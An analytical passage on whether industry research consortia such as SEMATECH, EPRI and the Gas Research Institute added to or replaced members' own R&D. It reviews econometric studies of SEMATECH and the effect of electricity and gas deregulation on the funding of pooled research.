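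Joint ventures that received public matching money also have a poor commercial record. Adams and Link (2017) found that a sample of those supported by the US Advanced Technology Program earned far less than they cost, often because the partners were potential competitors. But revenue is an incomplete measure, since the main reason to subsidize research is that it benefits people outside the venture.

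Rate recovery protects research from pressure on members' margins, but only while customers cannot switch to a supplier that charges nothing for research. In 1998, as competition spread through the electricity industry, Granger Morgan and Susan Tierney proposed in "Research Support for the Power Industry", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that Congress require all electricity and gas suppliers, and the companies that deliver the energy, to fund basic research. The requirement would not depend on an industry vote. As in Romer's plan, each company would choose where its money went. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half a per cent of the average price of electricity, would raise about $1 billion a year.

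The proposal would also set legal criteria to keep the research long-term. Such rules matter because compulsory funding does not by itself produce basic research. A charge in California raised about $62 million a year for public-interest energy research, but most of the money went to projects designed to show results quickly, partly because the state was to review the programme after four years.

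### Where the three positions part

The three positions differ on whether pools increase the total amount of research. Defenders expect a pool to revive work its members have dropped, while sceptics expect members to cut their own programmes in response.

When members' profit margins fall, defenders of consortia think tighter budgets will make sharing research more attractive, while sceptics expect members to cut their dues or leave. Supporters of compulsory or public money think a consortium's survival depends on where its income comes from. A good test is therefore a consortium that lost a guaranteed income when competition arrived.

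Sceptics predict that consortia will drift from basic research towards quick results wherever members set the agenda. Defenders reply that shared work has the most to offer in basic research. Among those who favour a levy or public money, Romer trusted firms to choose well, but Morgan and Tierney wanted the law to limit their choice.

The remaining dispute is about who controls the pool. Members have strong influence over a voluntary pool because they can leave it, and politicians can gain similar influence over one that depends on public money. Romer's boards would not depend on annual votes in Congress, but they would still have to please the firms that chose where to send the levy.

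## Whether SEMATECH added research or only saved its members money

SEMATECH is the best test of the disputed claim that pools add research, because economists have compared the research budgets of chip makers inside and outside it. The comparison is difficult, partly because the consortium changed a good deal in its first few years.

### How the consortium worked

American chip makers were in serious trouble when they began to plan SEMATECH. Intel and most of the industry had lost money in 1986. American companies were good at developing new devices but bad at manufacturing them. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that 80 to 90 per cent of the silicon wafers that entered an American production line came out at the other end, compared with 98 per cent in Japan. He said Japanese plants also got two to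 three times as many wafers out of the same machines in the same time.

Fourteen companies had joined by 1988, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Each paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department added up to $100 million a year, which brought the budget to about $200 million. The minimum and maximum favoured large companies. A firm with chip sales of $50 million paid 2 per cent of them, while a firm with sales of $3 billion paid half a per cent. Executives at smaller chip makers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more, according to Irwin and Klenow.

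SEMATECH had its own plant in Austin, Texas. Members lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Several executives said SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact. The consortium did not design or sell chips, and it placed no limits on members' own research.

SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing methods in Austin, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T, and pass them on to members. Progress was slow. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The staff also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a plant at full volume. Members were also wary of each other. William Spencer, a former SEMATECH chairman, recalled in a National Academies report that one company had told its engineer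 to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

Members were especially reluctant to share the manufacturing processes they competed on. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, give this as the main reason SEMATECH shifted in its second year from joint work among chip makers towards projects with their suppliers of machines and materials. Funding for projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Of the $990 million SEMATECH spent from 1988 to 1992, 37 per cent went to outside research and 35 per cent to its own plant, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Early results were uneven, and GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects with major American suppliers were behind schedule.

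This turn to suppliers fits Majewski's finding that direct competitors tend to outsource their joint research. It also made the results harder to keep within the consortium, because equipment makers want to sell to everyone. At first, SEMATECH made them wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Equipment makers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept an option to buy such equipment six to nine months before anyone else. *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the consortium's final report to the Defense Department, acknowledges that non-members benefited considerably from equipment they could buy on equal terms.

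A chip maker could therefore get much of the benefit without paying dues. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American companies joined, although the number of chip makers was growing rapidly. Two members, LSI Logic and Micron Technology, announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and a third, Harris, followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was handing out money to equipment companies instead.

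### Manufacturing research, not basic research

SEMATECH did not do basic research. Its goals, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), were about factory production. The consortium was to show in 1989 that it could make chips with 0.8-micron features at high yield, start factory production at 0.5 microns in 1990, and then aim for world leadership.

An article in Issues in Science and Technology lists SEMATECH among the consortia that look only three to five years ahead. SEMATECH also put considerable effort into performance standards for new equipment, which the article describes as closer to adopting technology than to creating it.

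Moore did not expect consortia to fill the gap in basic research. He said that companies could no longer afford large central laboratories for it because they could not capture all the benefits, and that the industry was "still mining the basic developments of the 1950s". He thought government had to pay for this work. The chip makers' other consortium, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, supported longer-term research at universities.

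SEMATECH's record therefore provides little evidence about whether a consortium can replace basic research. It provides more about whether companies use a consortium to add to their own research or to substitute for it, although SEMATECH was small compared with the research it might have replaced. Six of its members spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, roughly ten times SEMATECH's budget.

### Irwin and Klenow's estimate

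Irwin and Klenow asked whether the commitment hypothesis or the sharing hypothesis better described SEMATECH. Under the commitment hypothesis, the consortium did research whose results leak to outsiders. Firms would rather let others pay for such research, so SEMATECH had to offer them inducements to join, such as the subsidy and early access to equipment. Under the sharing hypothesis, the consortium mainly saved its members money, but each would still try to contribute as little as possible, so it needed compulsory dues. Irwin and Klenow argued that only the commitment hypothesis justifies a subsidy, since firms already have an incentive to save money.

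They defined a member's effective R&D as

RE_i = RI_i + (1 + λ)θ_i RS

Here RI_i is what firm i spends on its own research, and RS is the total that all members pay in dues. The government adds λ dollars for each dollar of dues, and for SEMATECH λ was 1. The last term, θ_i, is the value to firm i of a dollar of consortium research relative to a dollar of its own research.

Suppose 14 identical members each pay 1 per cent of their sales. With the government's contribution, the pool equals 28 per cent of one member's sales and is worth 28θ per cent of sales to each member. If consortium research is a perfect substitute for in-house research, each member cuts its own research by that amount. After adding its dues of 1 per cent, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1) per cent of sales.

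Irwin and Klenow's estimates imply a fall of about 1.4 per cent of sales. This makes θ equal to 2.4/28, or 0.086, so a dollar spent by SEMATECH was worth about 9 cents of each member's own research. Because all 14 members benefited at once and the government matched their dues, a dollar of dues replaced $2.40 of in-house research. Without the subsidy, it would have replaced $1.20.

For example, a member with sales of $1 billion might spend $120 million on research before joining. It then pays $10 million in dues, receives research worth $24 million to it, and cuts its own programme to $96 million. Its total spending falls to $106 million, but its effective R&D is still $120 million.

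The 9-cent estimate is probably too low, because the largest members paid much less than 1 per cent of their sales. The six members in Irwin and Klenow's data had average sales of about $3.5 billion in 1991, while the cap limited dues to $15 million. If their total spending fell by 1.4 per cent of sales, each replaced roughly $60 million of its own research with access to a $200 million pool. On that basis, a consortium dollar was worth about 30 cents to each member.

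Irwin and Klenow based the 1.4 per cent estimate on company accounts for 1970 to 1993. Their sample has 689 annual observations from 71 firms, including only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members. They used companies whose main business was semiconductors, which left out IBM, AT&T and other diversified members. The six members supplied only 32 observations from 1988 onwards.

Members' average R&D intensity rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards. Among non-members it rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent, but part of that increase may have come from new companies that did more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past. They also adjusted for its age, its R&D intensity in the previous year, and industry-wide changes.

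In their published results, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered R&D intensity by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. For members with combined sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, a fall of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of all R&D spending in the sample. Under the commitment hypothesis, membership could have raised spending by at most $100 million a year, the amount members paid in dues. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the results fit the sharing hypothesis better.

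The same method gives a less believable result for profits. It suggests that SEMATECH raised members' profits by 5 to 7 per cent of sales compared with non-members, though savings on research could explain only about 1.4 points of this. Members may have had some other advantage in those years, such as a better range of products, that made their sales grow faster. This would lower research as a share of sales even if no member cut its research budget. Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they left out Intel and when they measured research against assets instead of sales, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

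### Flamm and Wang's re-examination

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and the computer code but could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on their estimates for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. With the headings corrected, the published estimates for sales run from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.0 to 1.8.

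One of these estimates was also wrong, according to Flamm and Wang. The article gave a coefficient of −1.04, but they got −0.01 from the same data. Their unrounded figure, −0.0104, is exactly a hundredth of the published one, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. Flamm and Wang also could not reproduce most of the standard errors.

The choice of companies was another weakness. All six members in the sample were large chip makers with a broad range of products, and only five of the other firms were like them. Of the rest, 27 made a narrower range of chips, 10 designed chips without manufacturing them, 11 made simple components such as single transistors, and 12 did not make semiconductors. Statistical tests indicated that the makers of simple components and the suppliers of equipment and materials were too different to serve as a comparison.

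Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The table gives some of their estimates of how membership changed R&D intensity, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

| Firms compared | Data up to | All firms count equally | Larger firms count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms, as published (headings corrected) | 1993 | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
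| All 71 firms, recalculated | 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad chip makers only | 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and narrow chip makers | 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad chip makers only | 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| Broad and narrow chip makers, and firms that only design chips | 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The recalculated figures show no reliable effect when all firms count equally, and one shows a rise. When larger firms count for more, every estimate shows a fall, but the fall is more than twice as large in one sample as in another. A drop of 3.7 points would mean members had cut their research by roughly a quarter, which is hard to believe for a consortium of this size.

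These figures cover only the immediate effect. Companies change their research budgets gradually, so Flamm and Wang also calculated a long-run effect. They divided the immediate effect by 1 minus the carry-over, which is the share of last year's R&D intensity that persists into this year. For broad and narrow chip makers up to 1993, with larger firms weighted more heavily, the carry-over is 0.34, so the long-run effect is −1.52/0.66, or −2.3 points.

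Flamm and Wang also allowed the effect to vary from year to year. It stood out in 1998, when research rose sharply as a share of sales across the industry, but less so among members. They speculated that SEMATECH's earlier work had let members limit their spending while other companies spent heavily to catch up. However, when they used a method that avoids a known bias in calculations of this type, the margin of error was too large to support any conclusion.

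Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that their model did not describe the data well. At the symposium where Moore spoke, Flamm had instead reported a difference of about zero between members and non-members.

Even so, SEMATECH most likely reduced its members' R&D spending modestly. The estimates that give more weight to large firms all indicate a reduction, and none of the five members that answered Irwin and Klenow's survey said that SEMATECH had made it spend more. The figure of $300 million a year is much less certain.

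### Why lower spending need not mean less research

In the example of the firm with $1 billion in sales, spending fell by $14 million and the firm lost nothing. Moore's recollections suggest that something like this happened. Once chip makers could talk to each other without fear of antitrust suits, they found that they were mostly working on the same problems, and they cut back on duplicate work and research that led nowhere.

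Irwin and Klenow assumed that effective R&D stayed the same and did not measure it. They looked for an effect on productivity, which should have grown faster if members had more useful research than before, but the figures varied too much from year to year to show whether there was one. A fall in members' R&D spending is therefore compatible with their having as much research to use as before, somewhat more, or somewhat less.

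A fall in spending also does not prove that sharing was the main effect. Flamm and Wang point out that firms that coordinate their research can also reduce it if spillovers are small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, leaving the industry with less knowledge. This explanation seems less likely for SEMATECH because it left members free to set their own research budgets.

Accounting may explain part of the fall. At the symposium, Flamm asked how members had recorded their SEMATECH dues. If they did not count the dues as research, their reported research would fall even if they had only moved money from one budget to another. The six members in the sample together paid at most $90 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of their 1991 sales, so this accounting difference could explain no more than about a third of a 1.4-point fall.

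The total amount of research also depends on what the government and non-members spent. If members cut their spending by $300 million and the government put in $100 million, total spending fell by $200 million. The method measures only the difference between members and non-members, so members' actual cut was larger than the estimate if non-members spent less because they could buy better equipment, and smaller if non-members spent more to keep up.

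Some of the research may have moved to suppliers. Flamm and Wang found that equipment and materials companies that worked with SEMATECH generally had slightly higher R&D intensity, but the difference was well within the margin of error. They also argued that any savings would make chip making more profitable and attract new companies, whose research would offset some of the cuts over time.

Duplicate research can also be useful, particularly when nobody knows which approach will work. Issues in Science and Technology warns that an industry with a single shared vision may overlook promising alternatives. This risk was probably lower for SEMATECH than for a consortium in a young field, because chip makers broadly agreed on what they needed to do next.

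Flamm and Wang also rejected Irwin and Klenow's argument about subsidies. Even if no research leaks to rivals, an inventor usually cannot charge every customer the full value of an invention, so firms may do less research than would be best for society. A subsidy could then be justified even for a consortium that only shares costs. Neither study shows whether SEMATECH's subsidy was worth the money.

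### What SEMATECH was worth to its members

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the return members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. They did not estimate the return to society or the effect on members' own research, so the study does not show whether SEMATECH did anything members would not have done themselves.

In 1992 Intel estimated that it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. A SEMATECH strategist later claimed that members earned 540 per cent a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. SEMATECH had an interest in publicizing a high figure, so Intel's estimate is more believable. But Intel's estimate measures production savings and doesn't show that the company had more research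 to use.

John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarize, examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Announcements clearly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained.

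Competition between chip makers could explain this, since it passes most of a shared cost saving on to chip users. IBM could keep the saving because it used its own chips. The pattern is also a reason to doubt Irwin and Klenow's sample, which consisted of members that mainly sold chips. The diversified companies they left out may have had more to gain and changed their research budgets differently.

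The American industry's recovery is weaker evidence. American companies regained much of their lost market share in the years after SEMATECH began, and Moore gave SEMATECH part of the credit. But the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and memory chips had become less important than microprocessors. The economist David Mowery, who spoke at the same symposium, also cited Japan's long downturn and the arrival of new chip makers elsewhere. He said it was almost impossible to tell what would have happened without SEMATECH.

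### When the federal money ended

Members' willingness to keep paying is better evidence that they valued the consortium. By 1996, when federal support ended, the members together had contributed about $850 million, and the Defense Department had contributed about the same. Ham and colleagues put SEMATECH's budget at about $200 million a year from 1988 to 1994, $180 million in 1995–96, and $160 million in 1997–98, when it had no public money. The budget fell by about a fifth over the decade, but private payments rose from about $100 million to $160 million a year.

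Part of that increase came from foreign companies, which SEMATECH had begun admitting to a separate project on larger wafers. The project cost about $24 million a year, and 7 of its 13 founding members were foreign. If members paid equal shares, foreign companies contributed about $13 million in 1997, and the American members still paid close to $150 million.

According to Flamm and Wang, the only certain finding about SEMATECH is that a substantial share of its members thought it worth the money. This does not show that the consortium added research, because members would also pay for something that only saved them money. The dues had also become a small expense for the largest companies. Intel sold $13.6 billion of chips in 1995, so a payment of $15 million was about 0.1 per cent of its sales.

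SEMATECH's survival suggests that a consortium does not need permanent public money, though SEMATECH may have needed some to start. Clark McFadden, who chaired the discussion at the symposium, thought companies would probably not have formed it without the government. The government's participation created urgency and made most companies feel that they could not risk staying out. Mowery agreed that federal money had helped start the consortium, but questioned whether it had to continue for eight or nine years. A shorter grant or a loan might have been enough.

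The timing also helped, because federal support ended after the industry had recovered and members did not have to replace it while their profits were collapsing. SEMATECH's experience gives less reason to expect that members would keep funding a consortium if public money and profits disappeared together.

### A job that single firms had given up

The project on larger wafers is the clearest case of the consortium taking over work that single firms had stopped doing. Chip makers periodically move to larger silicon wafers, which hold more chips but require new machines. Intel had led the move to 150-millimetre wafers, and IBM the move to 200 millimetres. Each bought test wafers, subsidized equipment development and promised to buy the resulting machines. Both found that the costs outweighed the advantage of being first, according to Ham and colleagues. Developing equipment for the next move,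 to 300 millimetres, was likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous one, and no company was willing to lead it.

SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative in 1995 to work jointly on the move to 300mm wafers. Its members agreed on common standards and tested suppliers' machines. The previous change in wafer size had produced ten incompatible systems for carrying wafers. This time the initiative and Selete, a similar Japanese consortium, agreed to accept only two.

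However, the initiative did not replace the money that Intel and IBM had once spent. Early plans included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but members settled for $26 million over 18 months. They paid for testing and left suppliers to develop the machines at their own expense. The industry went into a downturn in 1997, and chip makers postponed the change. Suppliers that had kept to the original timetable had spent $25 million or more on each machine and were unlikely to sell many before 2002.

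Selete's members had agreed to pay more of the development costs themselves, so the delay left them with an expensive test facility they didn't yet need. In both cases, the shared timetable exposed many companies to the same mistake. But no chip maker suffered disproportionately, as Intel or IBM might have by going first.

Members of the initiative extended its work into 1999 despite the market downturn, although Samsung and LG Semicon left at the end of 1997. Samsung stayed in the Japanese consortium, so its departure was not simply a retreat from joint research. The initiative is an encouraging example of pooled research surviving a bad market, but each member paid only about $2 million a year.

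### SEMATECH's end and its successor

In 1999 SEMATECH reorganized as International SEMATECH, which combined American and foreign chip makers. By its 25th anniversary, its members and partners accounted for about half of the world's semiconductor production, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*. Major members soon left, and in the mid-2010s SUNY Polytechnic Institute, a public university in Albany, absorbed what remained of the consortium.

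The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip production and research, revived the idea by calling for a National Semiconductor Technology Center. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, reports that many observers cited SEMATECH as the precedent. The Commerce Department chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run the Center. In August 2025, under a new administration, the department declared its agreement with Natcast invalid and moved to take back up to $7.4 billion. Natcast depended almost entirely on federal money and had no established group of dues-paying companies like the one that kept SEMATECH going in 1996.

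## What happened to the electricity and gas institutes when competition came

SEMATECH gave up its federal money after its members had recovered. EPRI, the electric utilities' consortium, faced a harder test in the 1990s, when regulators began to open American electricity markets to competition. The utilities that paid EPRI's dues stood to lose both their monopolies and the right to pass the dues on to customers. The Gas Research Institute (GRI), EPRI's counterpart in natural gas, came under similar pressure at about the same time.

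### Research paid for through the electricity bill

The northeastern blackout of 1965 exposed weaknesses in the country's power supply. Individual utilities had neither the money nor the range of skills to deal with them, according to an anniversary issue of the EPRI Journal (1998). In 1971 senators proposed a federal agency to do the research, and the utilities founded EPRI in 1972 as their own alternative. It opened the next year and took over 55 projects from the utilities' trade association and an earlier research council.

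Each member utility paid EPRI dues based on its customers, generating capacity and revenue. In return, it received all of EPRI's results and could sit on EPRI's committees, but it could not choose which research to pay for. At EPRI's peak, its members owned about 90 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

The dues cost utilities almost nothing because they could recover them from customers. Regulators let utilities recover any cost they had prudently incurred (Borenstein and Bushnell, *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, 2015), and usually counted research among those costs. Research managers told Congress's auditors that utilities spent on average about 0.3 per cent of their 1994 revenue on research (GAO, *Electric Utility Restructuring*, 1998). At that rate, a utility with revenue of $1 billion would have spent $3 million, which would have raised its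 customers' bills by 0.3 per cent and left its profit unchanged.

The same rules gave a utility little reason to do research for its own advantage, because its regulator would probably pass any savings on to customers. But it also had no reason to hide its findings from a utility in the next state, which could not take its customers. Joint research therefore suited utilities unusually well.

EPRI's income was steady but limited. The EPRI Journal (1984) predicted that members would resist any large increase in the formula. Even so, the budget grew for most of the first two decades, and in a typical year 15 to 30 per cent of the projects were new. Despite its steady income, EPRI gave only 10 per cent of its research money to long-term research in 1974, with half going to near-term work and 40 per cent to intermediate projects.

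Much of the work was useful. EPRI developed a pocket test for toxic PCBs in transformer oil, which it says saved utilities more than $140 million in laboratory costs. It also found remedies for cracking in nuclear plant pipes, which by the mid-1980s had cut the resulting capacity losses tenfold. But guaranteed money also paid for work that few people used. According to the National Academies, only about 10 per cent of results in some areas during the 1980s were widely used within three to five years.

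### How competition reached the dues

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 encouraged competition in the wholesale market, where power producers sell to utilities. In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities to carry other producers' electricity on their lines at the same cost as their own power. By March 1998 at least 17 states, with more than half of the country's retail customers, had adopted plans to let customers choose a supplier.

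Once the market sets the price, a utility with $1 billion of revenue has to take its $3 million in research dues out of profit. If it earns $50 million a year, the dues cost it 6 per cent of its profit, or 12 per cent if competition halves that profit. An independent power producer that pays no dues can charge less or keep the difference.

Utilities also had less reason to share results. A better turbine or control system had once helped every utility in its own territory, but now it might be worth more to a competitor than to the company that had helped pay for it. According to the National Academies' account, the utilities' common interest in solving shared problems was "largely gone".

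Most utilities cut their research before they had lost any customers. GAO contacted 80 companies in 1996, and their research managers said they were cutting costs wherever they could to prepare for competition. They had begun to judge projects by whether the work would soon help lower electricity rates. Managers at 38 of the companies expected further research cuts, while only 2 expected increases.

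Members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, in 1995 prices, a drop of 29 per cent in two years. Twelve of the 80 companies left, but most stayed and paid less. (A later paper by Linda Cohen and Paroma Sanyal puts the fall in EPRI's budget at 71 per cent. This is probably a slip, since $300 million is 71 per cent of $424 million.)

EPRI's dues fell as its members cut their own research programmes. If members had been using EPRI as a cheaper substitute for their own research, one would expect the dues to have risen. Utilities' total spending on electricity research fell by about 33 per cent from 1993 to 1996, from an implied $710 million or so to $476 million, and EPRI's dues fell at least as fast. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies or years, but the National Academies' *The Persistent Underinvestment in Electric Power Innovation*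 also concludes that much of the cuts fell on EPRI.

GAO found in 1996 that many utilities were also moving from joint, long-term projects to private, short-term ones that might give them a competitive edge. Companies and government agencies delayed, shrank or cancelled projects in fuel cells, coal gasification, advanced gas turbines, wind power, solar cells and electricity storage. GAO warned that its account was incomplete because companies had started to treat information about their research as confidential.

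Writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Morgan and Tierney reported an even sharper change. Electric and gas companies cut their basic research by two-thirds from 1995 to 1996, while spending more on development projects. This is only one year's change, from a low base. But a general shortage of money would not explain why development grew, so the companies seem to have deliberately chosen which work to keep.

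Public money did not fill the gap. The Energy Department's spending on electricity research fell by about 30 per cent between 1995 and 1998 because Congress was cutting the federal budget. GAO also looked at 11 large state programmes, whose combined funding fell from $83 million to $58 million between 1993 and 1996, partly because utilities were contributing less to them.

California utilities planned deep cuts in research. UFTO's *New EIA report on Industry Mergers* (1999), a collection of newsletter notes on utility technology, reports what they told a conference in November 1998. Southern California Edison had spent $30 million on research in 1997 and budgeted $1.5 million for 1998. San Diego Gas & Electric said that four to five years was too long to wait for a new product. Pacific Gas and Electric expected its research funding to fall to about a quarter of the 1998 level and was looking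 to others for fundamental research.

All the utilities at the conference hoped to find outside money, which is a bad sign for a pool that depends on the same companies. Sacramento's publicly owned utility was an exception, as it had a stable programme and still spent 3.7 per cent of its revenue on research.

### From one subscription to a menu

EPRI responded by letting members buy research project by project. By 1997 its staff were listing proposed projects, which went ahead only if enough companies bought shares. The price of a share depended on how many companies joined and sometimes on their size. Companies that did not pay for a project did not get the results. Only about 10 per cent of EPRI's clients still supported all or most of the programme.

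The new system had advantages. It reduced free-riding by excluding non-payers. EPRI also promised to deliver results at a fixed price and on schedule, and because it had to find buyers for its research, the old complaint that the research went unused largely ended.

But projects that would benefit the members as a group can fail under such a system. Suppose ten members of equal size consider a $6 million project. Five value it at $1.1 million each, two at $0.8 million and three at $0.5 million, so it is worth $8.6 million in all. Split ten ways, it costs $600,000 each, and the three who value it at $0.5 million decline. The other seven would then have to pay about $857,000 each, which is too much for the two who value it at $0.8 million. That leaves five members paying $1.2 million each, more than the $1.1 million it is worth to them, and the project fails. When members paid a single subscription,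 EPRI's board could have funded such a project.

Long-term research is especially vulnerable to this problem because members are likely to disagree about its value. EPRI's managers recognized this and set aside about 12 per cent of the budget for strategic research. Half of that went to the business units, which dealt with members' current needs, and half to a separate unit for long-term or speculative work. Once the separate unit had shown that an idea was feasible, a business unit could develop it further, but only if it found members willing to pay.

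The 12 per cent was no lower than the 10 per cent for long-term research in 1974, though the categories are not the same. EPRI therefore seems to have protected a small core of long-term work. The greater loss was probably in the rest of the programme, where staff could previously continue a project for years without selling it to each member separately.

### Expecting competition and facing it

These figures show that research fell as competition approached, but not how much of the fall competition caused. States opened their markets at different speeds, so they can be compared. *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005) uses the accounts that nearly 200 investor-owned utilities filed with the federal regulator for 1989 to 1997. Investor-owned utilities did about 90 per cent of power producers' research.

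About a quarter of the observations showed no research, so Cohen and Sanyal first estimated what made a utility likely to do any, and then what determined how much it spent on research. They adjusted for the utility's revenue, credit rating, fuel, reliance on bought-in power and share of sales to industry, as well as for changes over time and how active the state's regulators had been in the 1970s.

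In the simplest comparison, research after 1992 fell about 18 per cent further at utilities in states that had at least begun to consider deregulation by 1996 than at utilities elsewhere. The margin of error is wide, but the result supports the view that the prospect of competition caused part of the decline.

Cohen and Sanyal then tried to separate the prospect from the event. The main part of their equation is

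ln R = 0.315 D − 0.494 P + 0.004 C + other factors

R is a utility's research spending. D measures how far its state had moved toward deregulation, from 0 for no activity to 3 for a law opening the retail market. P is the probability of full deregulation, predicted from the state's 1993 conditions, such as electricity prices. C is the percentage of customers eligible to choose a supplier.

If P rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, research falls by 39 per cent. Each step in D raises it by 37 per cent. (The article's text gives this effect as 0.32 per cent, but its dollar examples show a rise of about 32 per cent, the usual approximation.) Cohen and Sanyal concluded that uncertainty was reducing research, which might recover once companies knew what the new market would look like.

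The data do not support so strong a conclusion. For a state with a deregulation law and every customer eligible to switch, D is 3, P is 1 and C is 100, and the equation predicts that research will more than double. The record of California's utilities shows no such increase. The three measures also overlap, because P becomes 1 by definition when D reaches 3, so the equation cannot cleanly separate their effects. The estimate for P is less than twice its standard error.

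More importantly, there was hardly any retail competition in those years. Of the 18 states on Cohen and Sanyal's list of opening dates, only Rhode Island let any customers choose a supplier before the end of 1997. Their measure of competition therefore mostly reflects what legislators had promised. The study can compare vague expectations with definite plans, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing customers to a rival.

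Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, extended the period to 2000 and reached a gloomier conclusion. Utilities cut research when restructuring began, or when they merely expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, as the earlier paper had predicted, but fell again when the state passed its law. Over this longer period, greater competition also lowered research, as did its approach. In all, research fell by 78.6 per cent after restructuring.

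The later study is the better guide to competition itself, since markets had opened in several states by 2000. But the 78.6 per cent figure probably overstates how much research stopped, because some of the work had moved elsewhere. Cohen and Sanyal left the years after 1997 out of the earlier paper because some large utilities were then selling power plants and moving research into unregulated companies, which did not file the same accounts. Southern California Edison, for example, closed its research department while a new sister company competed for research money.

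Both papers support the claim that the expectation of competition is enough to cause large cuts. Their findings are less consistent about what happens afterwards, and neither reports changes in EPRI's dues separately. The effect on research with wide public benefits may also have lasted longer. Sanyal (2004), in *Powering a Green Progress*, estimated that a 1 per cent increase in overall market competition reduced utilities' environmental research by 1.1 per cent.

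### The gas surcharge

GRI's funding looked safer than EPRI's. It came from a surcharge on gas moved through interstate pipelines, and the federal regulator reviewed GRI's programme and budget every year. A gas company could not stop contributing simply by resigning, as a utility could with EPRI.

Once pipelines began to compete, GRI's income from the surcharge depended on how much they discounted their rates. If a pipeline company had to offer a discount to keep a customer, the rules allowed it to reduce its payment to GRI as well. This was a design flaw, because a compulsory charge should provide income that doesn't depend on discounting. Some utility managers and EPRI officials who studied GRI's example proposed a charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid, with no exemption for discounts.

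The surcharge did not protect GRI's choice of research either. The National Academies found in 1997 that GRI, like EPRI, had a shrinking budget, faced closer scrutiny and was under more pressure to meet its clients' short-term needs. Both had replaced top-down planning with programmes built around what clients currently wanted.

By late 1998 GRI's traditional funding was disappearing, according to UFTO's conference notes. GRI had reorganized around groups of customers and was looking for new ways to earn money. The surcharge later ended, and GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, has had less influence on the industry's future. The National Academies attribute this to the opening of retail gas markets, the fragmentation that followed the boom in shale gas, and regulators' reluctance to let companies recover research costs from customers.

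The successor is still large, with revenue of about $112 million according to Cause IQ, a database of non-profits. But a non-profit can stay large through contract work without doing the research that a general surcharge once paid for.

### What EPRI sells now

EPRI is larger and still has most of its industry as members. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $510 million in 2025, including $244 million in membership fees and $262 million in "supplemental" income from contracts for particular projects and government grants. According to EnergyTech's profile, *Electric Power Research Institute*, EPRI works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries, and its members collect about 90 per cent of US electric utility revenue.

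| | Before the cuts | 1996–98 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | $424 million (1994) | $300 million (1996) | $244 million (2025), or about $115 million in 1995 prices |
| Total budget or revenue | Growing for most of the first two decades | About $500 million (1998) | $510 million (2025) |
| Membership | About 90% of US generating capacity at its peak | About 700 members | About 90% of US utility revenue |
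| What a member bought | The whole programme | Single projects | Single programmes and projects, often with a minimum payment |
| Long-term or exploratory work | 10% (1974) | About 12% (1997) | 6% on "technology innovation" (2025) |

The dues for 1994 and 1996 are in 1995 prices. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, so after inflation members now pay a little over a quarter of what they paid in 1994. This comparison overstates the decline, because EPRI now sells as supplemental projects some of the work that dues used to cover. Total revenue is a fairer measure, and after inflation it is about half of the 1998 budget.

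Member numbers are harder to compare because investor-owned utilities took part in 26 mergers between 1992 and 1999. EPRI could have lost many members while those remaining ran the same plants and served the same customers. The "technology innovation" figures may also understate long-term work by leaving out exploratory research in the other programmes.

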